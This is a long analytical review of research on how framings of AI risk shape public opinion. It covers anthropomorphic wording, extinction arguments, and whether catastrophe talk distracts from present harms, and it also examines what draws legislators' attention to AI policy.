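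The finding on safety testing is less reliable than its Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues used different questions on this topic before and after the reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If the second set drew more doubtful answers, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people had read. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable because that question was the same both times.

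The main part of the experiment tested the effect of wording. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or of recommendation systems, in either human-like or plain language. They read that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the plain one. Hou and colleagues compared the two wordings on 13 measures. With both technologies taken together, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 measures and was inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers.

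The experiment gives little support, at least for a single reading, to the many critics who say that describing AI as thinking or deciding misleads the public. But in a German study of 862 readers, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) found that people trusted AI more when a news-style article described it in machine-like terms. The experiment's 13 measures did not include trust, so both results could be right.

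A direct statement may also work better than a careful choice of verbs. In a pilot survey of 250 people for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a brief definition of AI as a way of finding patterns in data improved people's understanding. Two versions of the definition, one of which stated that AI has no awareness, also made people less likely to describe AI as sentient.

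### Arguments about extinction

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, describes an informal poll that tested extinction arguments one by one. The group asked people how likely advanced AI was to wipe out or disempower humanity, showed each person one argument and then asked again. In the main round of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 per cent.

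In an earlier round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. The sample was small, but the result suggests that an extinction argument can lose its effect, or even backfire, when readers also see a reply.

The poll included a decoy "argument" that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people rated it the third most compelling. This is a good reason to be cautious about any study that asks people which messages they find compelling.

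In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 messages on six themes and showed them, four at a time, to 1,063 Americans, who picked the most and least compelling from each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who think the risk of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to do badly.

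They offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay little attention to dangers that have no link to their own lives. The message test could not check any of these. Last place among six themes also doesn't show that extinction warnings have no effect, since respondents had to reject something in every set. Anyone planning a petition about AI could still reasonably start with jobs.

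People who warn of AI catastrophe often cite statements by experts and company heads, but these did badly in two informal tests. Expert opinion was the least effective argument AI Impacts tried. In a round of message testing described in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), liberals found warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Respondents supported the six policies in that test whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so persuading them of the danger may not have been necessary to win their support.

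A long talk seems to change people's views more than reading a paragraph does, at least among people who chose to attend. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes and then answered questions and objections. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

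The median overstates the change because people chose from broad bands, so it could only move by a whole band. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. There was no comparison group, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker.

Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. Professionals seem hard to persuade in other research too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found only a slight and uncertain rise in concern after they read short texts on AI safety. If this pattern is general, extinction warnings will most affect people hearing them for the first time, and the number of such people falls every year.

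(Whether such warnings crowd out concern about present harms is a separate matter, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested.)

### Choosing between safety and innovation

People can easily support both innovation and safety when a survey asks about them separately. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, instead asked people to weigh one against the other. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because these features were combined at random,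 the researchers could work out how much each one added to a proposal's appeal.

Whether a proposal put safety or innovation first made the largest difference to people's choices. They chose safety-first proposals roughly 56 per cent of the time and innovation-first proposals roughly 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. That gap was about four times as large as those for government over company control and for international over national rules.

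The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. In China the result was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Views on who should be in charge varied more between countries. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference between the two.

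Political ideology made no difference to these choices, but people who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety. This survey finding is only a correlation, so even combined with the framing experiments, it does not show that a frightening article will produce demand for safety rules. When Palm and colleagues tested the effect of an article directly, support for regulation moved by just 0.21 points out of a possible 6.

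Lundgren and Tallberg gave all respondents a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks before they chose between proposals, so the preference for safety does not depend on hearing only one side. However, respondents could choose safety without giving up a better medicine or a cheaper product, and companies that oppose an actual bill will certainly mention its drawbacks.

### What a single session leaves out

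The framing experiments all measured opinions within minutes of reading, so it is hard to tell whether readers had changed their minds or were repeating what they remembered. Brodeur and colleagues used the same kind of scale to ask readers what the text had claimed about AI's effect on the environment and what they themselves believed. A cooperative reader may well give similar answers to both questions.

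The participants were also unusually attentive, partly because they were paid. Brodeur and colleagues recruited people through the website Prolific for $0.75 each, and Hou and colleagues used the same site and paid $16.50 for a longer task. The seven-country survey used Dynata, whose panel members earn points they can exchange for rewards such as gift cards or airline miles, according to the FrameWorks Institute. Hou and colleagues also excluded anyone who scored below 7 out of 9 on a reading test. Most people who come across an article about AI will not read it nearly that closely, so the effect on a whole population would be smaller than the effect on these readers.

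Someone who sees a similar story every week for a year may change their views much more than someone who reads one article. Hou and colleagues mention this possibility for human-like wording. But readers in the experiments by Palm and by Brodeur saw only one side, with no rival message to weaken its effect.

Researchers do not yet know how long the effects last. Brodeur and colleagues left the question to future research, and none of the other experiments on AI messages described here followed up with readers weeks later. The closest evidence comes from studies of chatbots persuading people on other subjects.

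*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a pilot in which 4,423 people used a chatbot over several weeks. Whenever the topic came up, the chatbot argued to some participants that social media was good for mental health and gave the rest a balanced account. While the chatbot had these instructions, the groups differed by 0.17 standard deviations, a small effect. The difference fell to 0.10 three weeks later and to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, nine weeks after the instructions ended.

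The effects of stronger persuasion also faded. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI system moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points on average, but only 1.9 points remained at a follow-up typically ten months later. If the 0.67-point effect of the worrying article in the study by Palm and colleagues faded at the same rate, about 0.1 of a point would remain. This is only a rough estimate, because the effect of an article may fade faster or slower than that of a conversation.

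People may not act on a changed opinion, even if it lasts. Economists tested rival political messages about AI and jobs in several countries. They found that the messages shifted people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less willing to take part in political action.

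## Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Warnings of extinction from AI can raise people's estimate of the danger, at least for a while, and critics worry that present harms are then neglected. This distraction argument became prominent in 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Leading scientists and company heads then signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

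### The argument and its premises

In May 2023, two Oxford professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter, urged people to "recognise when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on the problems of today. Soon afterwards, an editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that the doomsday story encourages countries to race each other, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that the story lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The editorial called the warnings "a magician's sleight of hand", a phrase that the philosopher Huw Price (2023) quotes and attacks in *Big Bang, Low Bar*.

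In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender listed neglected harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination and wage theft by management software. They accused corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that directs regulators towards imaginary dangers. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that people may come to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of avoiding an apocalypse.

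These writers mostly made their case in opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned it into numbered premises, which go roughly like this:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives come to dominate policy debates, where they argue for self-regulation;
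   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - political leaders aim their bills at AI systems that may exist one day.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

Both premises are empirical. The first is that one kind of talk has four effects, and the second is that attention is scarce enough for those effects to take some of it away from present harms. Critics also need a value judgement that the list leaves out, that present harms deserve the attention more. Without it, shifting attention away from present harms could be sensible.

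Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the first premise. They think ChatGPT caused both the worry about catastrophe and the rise in generative AI investment, which grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, but by playing risks down. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

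They concluded that the argument is "largely unsupported", which is a fair judgement of the evidence its proponents had offered. However, their version of the argument is harder to defend than it needs to be. It combines four effects, but a critic of catastrophe talk needs only one of them to be real and harmful. A few counterexamples from California can't rule that out. One of the authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

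### What happened when people read the headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the argument on individual readers. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

The researchers assigned people at random to one of four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another saw five about immediate harms, and a third saw five about benefits. The fourth saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

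The experiments included 19 measures, one of which was whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development. The published article concentrates on three: people's ratings of how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the average answer, compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks a change that could be due to chance after correction for the 69 hypotheses tested.

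| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause catastrophe (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31* |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14* |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

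The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, made AI seem more capable of immediate harm. The only result that supports the distraction argument is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction and didn't recur in June. A simple average of the May and June figures is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be a very small distraction even if it were real.

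People were most concerned about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. They also rated AI as more capable of causing such immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. This was true even of people who had just read about threats to humanity.

However, people rated the impact of catastrophe and immediate harms about the same, which is odd if they were picturing the end of humanity. This is possibly because somebody who has already given job losses a 9 can rate catastrophe only one point higher. Rating scales also let people call everything important, so they are a weak test of whether one concern displaces another. The first two experiments also included rankings, which force a choice.

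The article's title says that existential risk narratives "do not distract". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Five headlines can show little more than that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) also takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

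### Shares and volumes

Much of the dispute about institutions comes from confusing the share of attention a topic gets with the amount. Suppose the press publishes 100 articles about AI in a month, 10 of them about catastrophe and 90 about other harms. A year later it publishes 300 in a month, 60 of them (20 per cent) about catastrophe and 240 about other harms. Somebody who looks only at shares will see other harms fall from 90 to 80 per cent of the coverage, although readers now get well over twice as many articles about them.

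If the total had stayed at 100, the same change in shares would have cut the number of articles on other harms from 90 to 80. The total has to grow by only 12.5 per cent to keep that number at 90.

Coverage of AI grew a great deal after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but only a small part of it concerned catastrophe. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7 per cent mentioned existential risks. Half mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, and a third mentioned legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination. A language model sorted the articles' claims, and a check of 1,060 claims found about 15 per cent in a plainly wrong category. Errors on that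 scale are very unlikely to explain why societal risks were mentioned about seven times as often as existential ones.

Those figures cover the whole period at once and cannot show a trend. A smaller Swedish study does show one. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, read 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI published up to October 2023. They judged 31 to be mainly about short-term risks, 11 about long-term or existential ones and 32 about no risk at all. After ChatGPT's release, the pieces on short-term risks increased more than those on long-term risks. No politician wrote about long-term risks. (One of the researchers had earlier co-written a piece whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", so a colleague classified that one.)

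Some articles refer to "AI risks" without saying which, so a reader could take them as warnings about deepfakes or about extinction. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that such articles became more common after ChatGPT's release, and that the share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

Research conferences are the clearest real example of the difference between share and volume. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. "Safety" here means research on aligning, interpreting or securing very capable systems, and "ethics" means research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

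| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |

Silva writes that safety has overshadowed ethics. Safety papers did overtake ethics papers at these conferences, but the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, and their share of all papers also rose. If safety research displaced anything there, it was research on neither subject. Ethics might still have grown faster without the competition, since some of the people who wrote the 1,282 safety papers could have worked on discrimination instead, but the counts can't show whether it would have.

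Silva's stronger complaint is that the new field rarely addresses direct harms to society. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mention them, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers from the six years, eight mention race and none makes it a central topic. If governments and funders then treat "safety" as covering everything that can go wrong with AI, research on racial bias could lose standing even as more of it is published.

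### Where attention is scarcer

A 2023 review by Grunewald, on which Swoboda and colleagues rely, was probably the first attempt to check the distraction argument against institutional evidence. Grunewald found that interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown since the warnings of catastrophe that spring, and that organisations working on present harms still received grants. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that autumn, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Britain's AI summit did emphasise existential risk, but Grunewald thought this natural for an international meeting, much as climate summits concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to others.

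This evidence makes a sudden collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a slow decline. ChatGPT increased interest in nearly everything connected with AI, so searches for AI ethics could have risen even while talk of catastrophe was drawing some people away. Funders also often take longer than a few months to change what they fund.

Critics can reply that they fear losing legislators' time and staff expertise, which are scarcer than readers' concern. A newspaper website can add pages and a conference can accept more papers, but a legislative committee has limited hours and few staff who understand the technology. The example with a fixed total of 100 applies here, because any hour the committee spends on runaway AI is unavailable for other issues.

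The available legislative records do not show catastrophe taking up most of that time. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Two were about present concerns, journalism and election deepfakes. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, which is consistent with the *Nature* editorial. But Leach found that speakers ranked AI's promised benefits above its current harms, so the utopian framing may have drawn more attention away from present harms than the catastrophic framing did.

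State legislatures seem to have been even less preoccupied with catastrophe. Of the state committee reports that *Regulating AI* examined, 44 per cent discussed misinformation and 27 per cent discussed overreliance on AI in making decisions. Only 13 per cent mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm.

The critics' best institutional evidence comes from AI developers' own frameworks, which state which dangerous abilities in a model would oblige them to add safeguards. According to Silva, these mostly cover biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most set no such threshold for racial discrimination. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere are exceptions. That is a real gap, but developers also have to obey ordinary law. *Brainrot* (2026) suggests that legal duties lead companies to prioritize discrimination and hate speech, and that they neglect harms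 that are harder to identify, such as damage to users' mental health. On that account, companies' priorities depend more on the law and on how easily a harm can be identified than on talk of extinction.

Researchers may also move between AI safety and AI ethics less easily than the distraction argument implies. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped 6,442 papers and found that 83 per cent of collaborative links stayed within one field or the other. Established researchers in the two fields rarely work together, so few are likely to be switching between them. The fields are more likely to compete for new students, new posts and seats on advisory bodies.

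To test whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, researchers would need to track scarce resources over time: hearing hours, regulators' staff, grants, and bills that reached a vote. They could start with the data behind *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which scores more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents on how fully they cover each of 24 kinds of risk. If the distraction argument is right, work on discrimination or privacy should fall below its earlier trend after a surge of catastrophe talk, and fall further where the surge was stronger. Two such surges came in the spring of 2023 and with the laboratory staff's warnings of September 2026. Researchers could then ask committee staff which bills they set aside and why.

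### The reverse charge

If attention is scarce, concern about present harms could equally crowd out preparation for a catastrophe. Politicians have used the distraction argument to rank risks. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but conceded that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

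Price, who used to direct a Cambridge centre on existential risk, thinks such dismissals ignore the basic safety rule that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price offers this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity. Even at that level, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people would be 800.

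An obvious objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median estimate for outcomes such as extinction was 5 per cent. Many critics would reject that figure as guesswork, and this disagreement about the size of the risk matters more than any disagreement about attention. A shift of resources towards catastrophe will seem overdue to someone who believes the 5 per cent and wasteful to someone who thinks the true figure is near zero.

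The evidence that attention to present harms distracts from catastrophic risk is no stronger than the evidence for the opposite claim. The number of safety papers grew 38-fold at conferences that were also accepting more ethics papers, so it is hard to argue that either field crowded out the other.

Some work addresses both present harms and catastrophic risks. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. An essay in Noema by writers sceptical of superintelligence makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, where a flawed and not very intelligent system could kill millions. But the overlap is only partial. Swoboda and colleagues point out that cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data helps people now but, on some accounts of existential risk, would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A regulator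 with a single technical team would have to decide whether that team should do this work.

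## What makes legislators pay attention to AI?

Legislators have little time for AI, and advocates of every framing compete for it. The best direct evidence on what gets legislators' attention is still a 2021 email experiment. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the experiment's main results, in which stories drew no more attention than facts, and ethical framings no more than economic ones.

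### Stories and facts by email

The emails invited state legislators to a webinar on AI policy. They came in six versions, each combining one of three kinds of content with one of two frames. The content was a story, neutral expert information with fact sheets, or background on the think tank that sent the email. The frame was either economic, emphasizing technological competition, or ethical. One story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about facial recognition and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams.

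Offices that received a story engaged 34 per cent more than those that received only the background. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent, and Schiff and Schiff regard the two approaches as equally effective. They add that the ethical and economic frames also did equally well within each party.

Those percentages are relative, so the absolute effect depends on how many offices engaged with the plain email. That number was probably small. When the same researchers invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey that December, about 2 per cent did. Clicking on a link is less work than filling in a survey, so engagement with the plain email may have been higher. If 5 in 100 offices engaged with it, a story would have added 1.7 offices per 100, and expert information 1.4. If 20 in 100 did, a story would have added nearly seven.

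The emails also differed in their links, which took legislators in the comparison group to the think tank's website and the others to a story or a fact sheet. Part of the gain may only reflect that an organisation's website is less appealing to click on.

A click is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, since an aide may have done the clicking, and a legislator might read about facial recognition in order to argue against regulating it. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) points out that theories of lobbying assume that information changes which policies legislators support, but that little direct evidence backs this up. Zelizer's experiment gave randomly chosen state legislators research on proposals already before them. A similar experiment with AI bills would come much closer to measuring votes than a webinar invitation can.

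Some legislatures were much more responsive than others. Those with more staff and resources engaged more, which is unsurprising because some state legislatures meet for only about a month a year. Engagement was also higher in states that had not yet passed any AI laws. Advocates would therefore get the most clicks from well-staffed legislatures that are new to the subject. However, the legislatures that most need outside information often lack the staff to read it.

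Email experiments on other subjects give mixed evidence on whether stories or facts work better. Researchers at Penn State found that policymakers engaged more with emails about substance use research when the sender described their own experience of substance use (Brennen 2025, *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*). In Denmark, Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg offered tailored reports to more than 6,000 political candidates, and statistics and public opinion attracted the most interest (PoliSciData, *Why Politicians Click*). Candidates have an obvious reason to open reports on public opinion because they need votes.

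None of the stories that Schiff and Schiff describe involved extinction or loss of control. The economic emails were closest to the utopian framing, and the ethical ones were about present harms. Their experiment therefore offers little guidance on how legislators react to warnings of catastrophe.

### Who talks about AI first?

The influence of public opinion on legislators is harder to study than that of a think tank's direct email, because politicians and the public may both be reacting to the same news. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tried to find out which group reacts first.

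Schiff collected about 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff then used lists of keywords to identify three frames: innovation, ethics and competition between countries. A message could count towards more than one frame.

One statistical method tested whether Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public did. It cannot show who posted first, because it compares posts from the same week. A second method tested whether the public's messages helped predict what Congress posted over the next two weeks, after accounting for what Congress and the newspaper had already published.

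The table shows how many extra messages Congress posted in the same week that public activity was one standard deviation (a fairly typical fluctuation) higher.

| Subject of messages | Congress's weekly average | Extra messages | Increase | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% | Very unlikely |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% | Unlikely |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% | Possibly |
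| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% | Easily |

(The weekly average looks low. Spread evenly over three years, 1,477 messages would come to about 9.5 a week, and measured against that the overall increase would be about 16 per cent.)

The second method produced much the same pattern. Public messages accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and Congress had no comparable influence on the public. Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI in general, but on only one of the three frames, innovation. This limited influence is notable because an earlier study of 100 policy topics found that the general public does not lead Congress at all.

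The evidence for a difference between innovation and ethics is weak. The reported significance levels suggest that each estimate has a margin of error of more than a third of a message a week, so the true effects could easily be equal. Only about 5 per cent of the public messages were about ethics, compared with 19 per cent about innovation, and Schiff acknowledges that the public may have some influence on ethics that the study did not detect.

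People who add #AI to their messages are also not representative of the public. Many of them probably work in technology or invest in it, and Schiff thinks the mix of users explains much of their interest in innovation. The study also cannot rule out that hashtag users and congressional offices were responding to the same events, such as a product launch or a scandal, and that the hashtag users posted sooner. Schiff warns against treating the results as proof that the public caused anything.

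Members of Congress became much more interested in ethics over those three years. The share of their AI messages that mentioned it rose from almost nothing to about half, overtaking innovation, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8. Something other than the hashtag's users must have driven most of that change. Newspapers are one candidate, since more than 90 per cent of the *Times* articles touched on ethics by the end of 2019, up from about 70 per cent. Advocacy groups are another, since legislators opened emails about ethics as readily as emails about economics. If worries about AI mostly reach Congress through journalists and organisations, a campaign to frighten or reassure the whole public may be an indirect way to influence legislators.

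### Ethics in the introduction

More discussion of ethics did not mean more policy on it. Of the 63 federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 that Schiff studied, ethics appeared in 57 and innovation in 59. But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 of them, and ethics in only 12. Ethics tended to appear in introductions and mission statements, and less in the more specific parts of the documents.

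Many documents also treated ethics as a means to another end. The Department of Commerce, for example, worried that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance" of AI. On that reasoning, an agency should address bias because distrustful customers won't buy the product, and has little reason to address unfairness that customers don't notice.

The same gap appears in the lists of problems and solutions. Forty-one documents mentioned fairness and bias, and 25 mentioned human or civil rights. Yet these subjects, together with inequality, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values, made up only about 16 per cent of mentions of problems. More than half of the proposed solutions involved cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training for workers. Forty-six documents mentioned the public, but only 24 proposed any public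 engagement.

Schiff suggests that agencies' limited remits played a part, along with the lack of workable or acceptable proposals. A road safety agency knows how to make rules for driverless cars but has no power over inequality. Each agency therefore narrows a broad ethical aim set by the White House to the work it already does.

By 2020, neither scandals about AI's present harms nor alarm about its distant future had made much of an impression on the officials who wrote federal strategy. Only ten documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest involving AI, while 40 mentioned events such as technical advances or moves by rival countries. Few mentioned wrongful arrests, crashes of self-driving cars, or the warnings of well-known figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, although newspapers had covered those warnings widely.

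One person classified all the documents. Almost all of them came from the executive branch, so scandals may have influenced legislators without appearing in an agency's report. Privacy and safety often appeared as routine engineering tasks, with little mention of the people they protect. Schiff suggests, more hopefully, that an ethical aim may have to become routine in this way before an agency can act on it.

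### How AI became a party matter

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states, taken in late 2021 and early 2022, with case studies of bills that became law between 2019 and 2022.

Legislators in the survey agreed on general statements. Almost all (96 per cent) supported managing AI carefully, and 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait. But the parties differed widely on some more specific questions.

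| Legislators who said that | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| They would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| The risks of personalised recommendations outweigh the benefits | 53% | 48% |
| The risks of self-driving vehicles outweigh the benefits | 28% | 31% |
| The risks of police use of AI outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
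| The risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |
| They prefer formal regulation to looser oversight | 67% | 38% |

Only about 43 of the 129 were Democrats, so gaps of five or ten points mean very little. The gaps of 29 points or more, on policing, weapons and formal regulation, are much harder to attribute to chance. Legislators who answered a survey on AI were also probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

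The case studies suggest how agreement in principle breaks down. Jacobson and colleagues identify four "partisan triggers": the way people define the problem, the policy tool they propose, the groups that testify, and the existing policy area a bill falls into.

Idaho is the clearest example of the first trigger. In 2019 its Republican-dominated legislature considered a bill that originally required proof that software used to help decide which defendants to release before trial was free of bias. Supporters told a committee that the software could allow racial discrimination, and a Republican opponent denied that any such bias existed. A representative of the state's defence lawyers called the danger "theoretical" and said the existing bail system was unfair to the poor. The bill's Republican sponsor then argued for transparency instead, saying that nobody could see how the software weighed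 each factor. After the bill narrowly cleared the committee, its backers dropped the requirement for proof. Both chambers then passed it with support from both parties and no votes against it from either.

The sponsor had changed the bill as well as the argument for it, so the new framing alone may not explain why votes changed. Legislators who disliked the original requirement no longer had to vote for it. The bill also had support from the bail insurance industry, which earns money when defendants need bail and stood to lose business to the software. The industry's trade body helped draft the bill, and the trade body's director told the committee to leave racial bias to academics and concentrate on opening up the software.

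In Illinois the policy tool seems to have mattered more. In 2019, legislators from both parties easily passed a law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, legislators proposed that employers who relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person should report the race and ethnicity of applicants. The proposal carried no penalties, but a small group of Republicans voted against it, and some legislators called it a burden on small businesses.

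Two Colorado bills illustrate the influence of witnesses. In 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote split along party lines. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and police forces, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from the security industry and one from the software company Clearview AI. Some Republicans supported this bill even though it was stricter than the first, since it paused new purchases.

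The second Colorado bill covered schools as well as the police, which also kept it from becoming just another dispute about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". AI touches so many areas of policy that advocates can attach a bill to whichever area has the most favorable politics.

These explanations are plausible, but four cases cannot show which trigger matters most. The two Colorado bills differed in their witnesses, subject and remedy, and the insurers' opposition alone might explain the party-line vote. With four possible triggers, a researcher could probably explain almost any vote after the fact. The cases also exclude every bill that failed, so if partisanship caused some of those failures, its effect was larger than these cases suggest.

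The survey and the cases help explain why the results of the email experiment were so even. Legislators in both parties clicked on ethical messages, including the story of Williams, who is black. But the parties divided over bills on racial discrimination by AI. A frame can attract equal attention from both parties and still lose one party's votes for a bill.

Even when the parties supported the same bills, they may have done so for different reasons. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that some Republicans accepted mild rules, such as telling job applicants about AI, because the rules implied that using it was acceptable and might prevent stricter ones. Some Democrats accepted the same rules as a first step towards stricter ones.

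### What has changed since ChatGPT

All of these studies used data from before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when many legislators had never dealt with an AI bill. State legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. In 2025 alone, Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* counted 385, with at least one in every state, while the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* counted more than 1,000. The two counts must use different definitions of an AI bill, but both far exceed the 2019–2022 total.

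The findings have probably not all aged equally. A legislature with more staff will still read more email, so that result should hold. The extra interest from states without AI laws is more doubtful, because it may have come from novelty, and an email about AI is no longer a novelty anywhere. The even response from the two parties may also have gone. Jacobson and colleagues report that AI developers now lobby in a more coordinated way and that disputes over stronger rules have replaced some of the early agreement. (Voters have divided along party lines too, though that is a separate question.)

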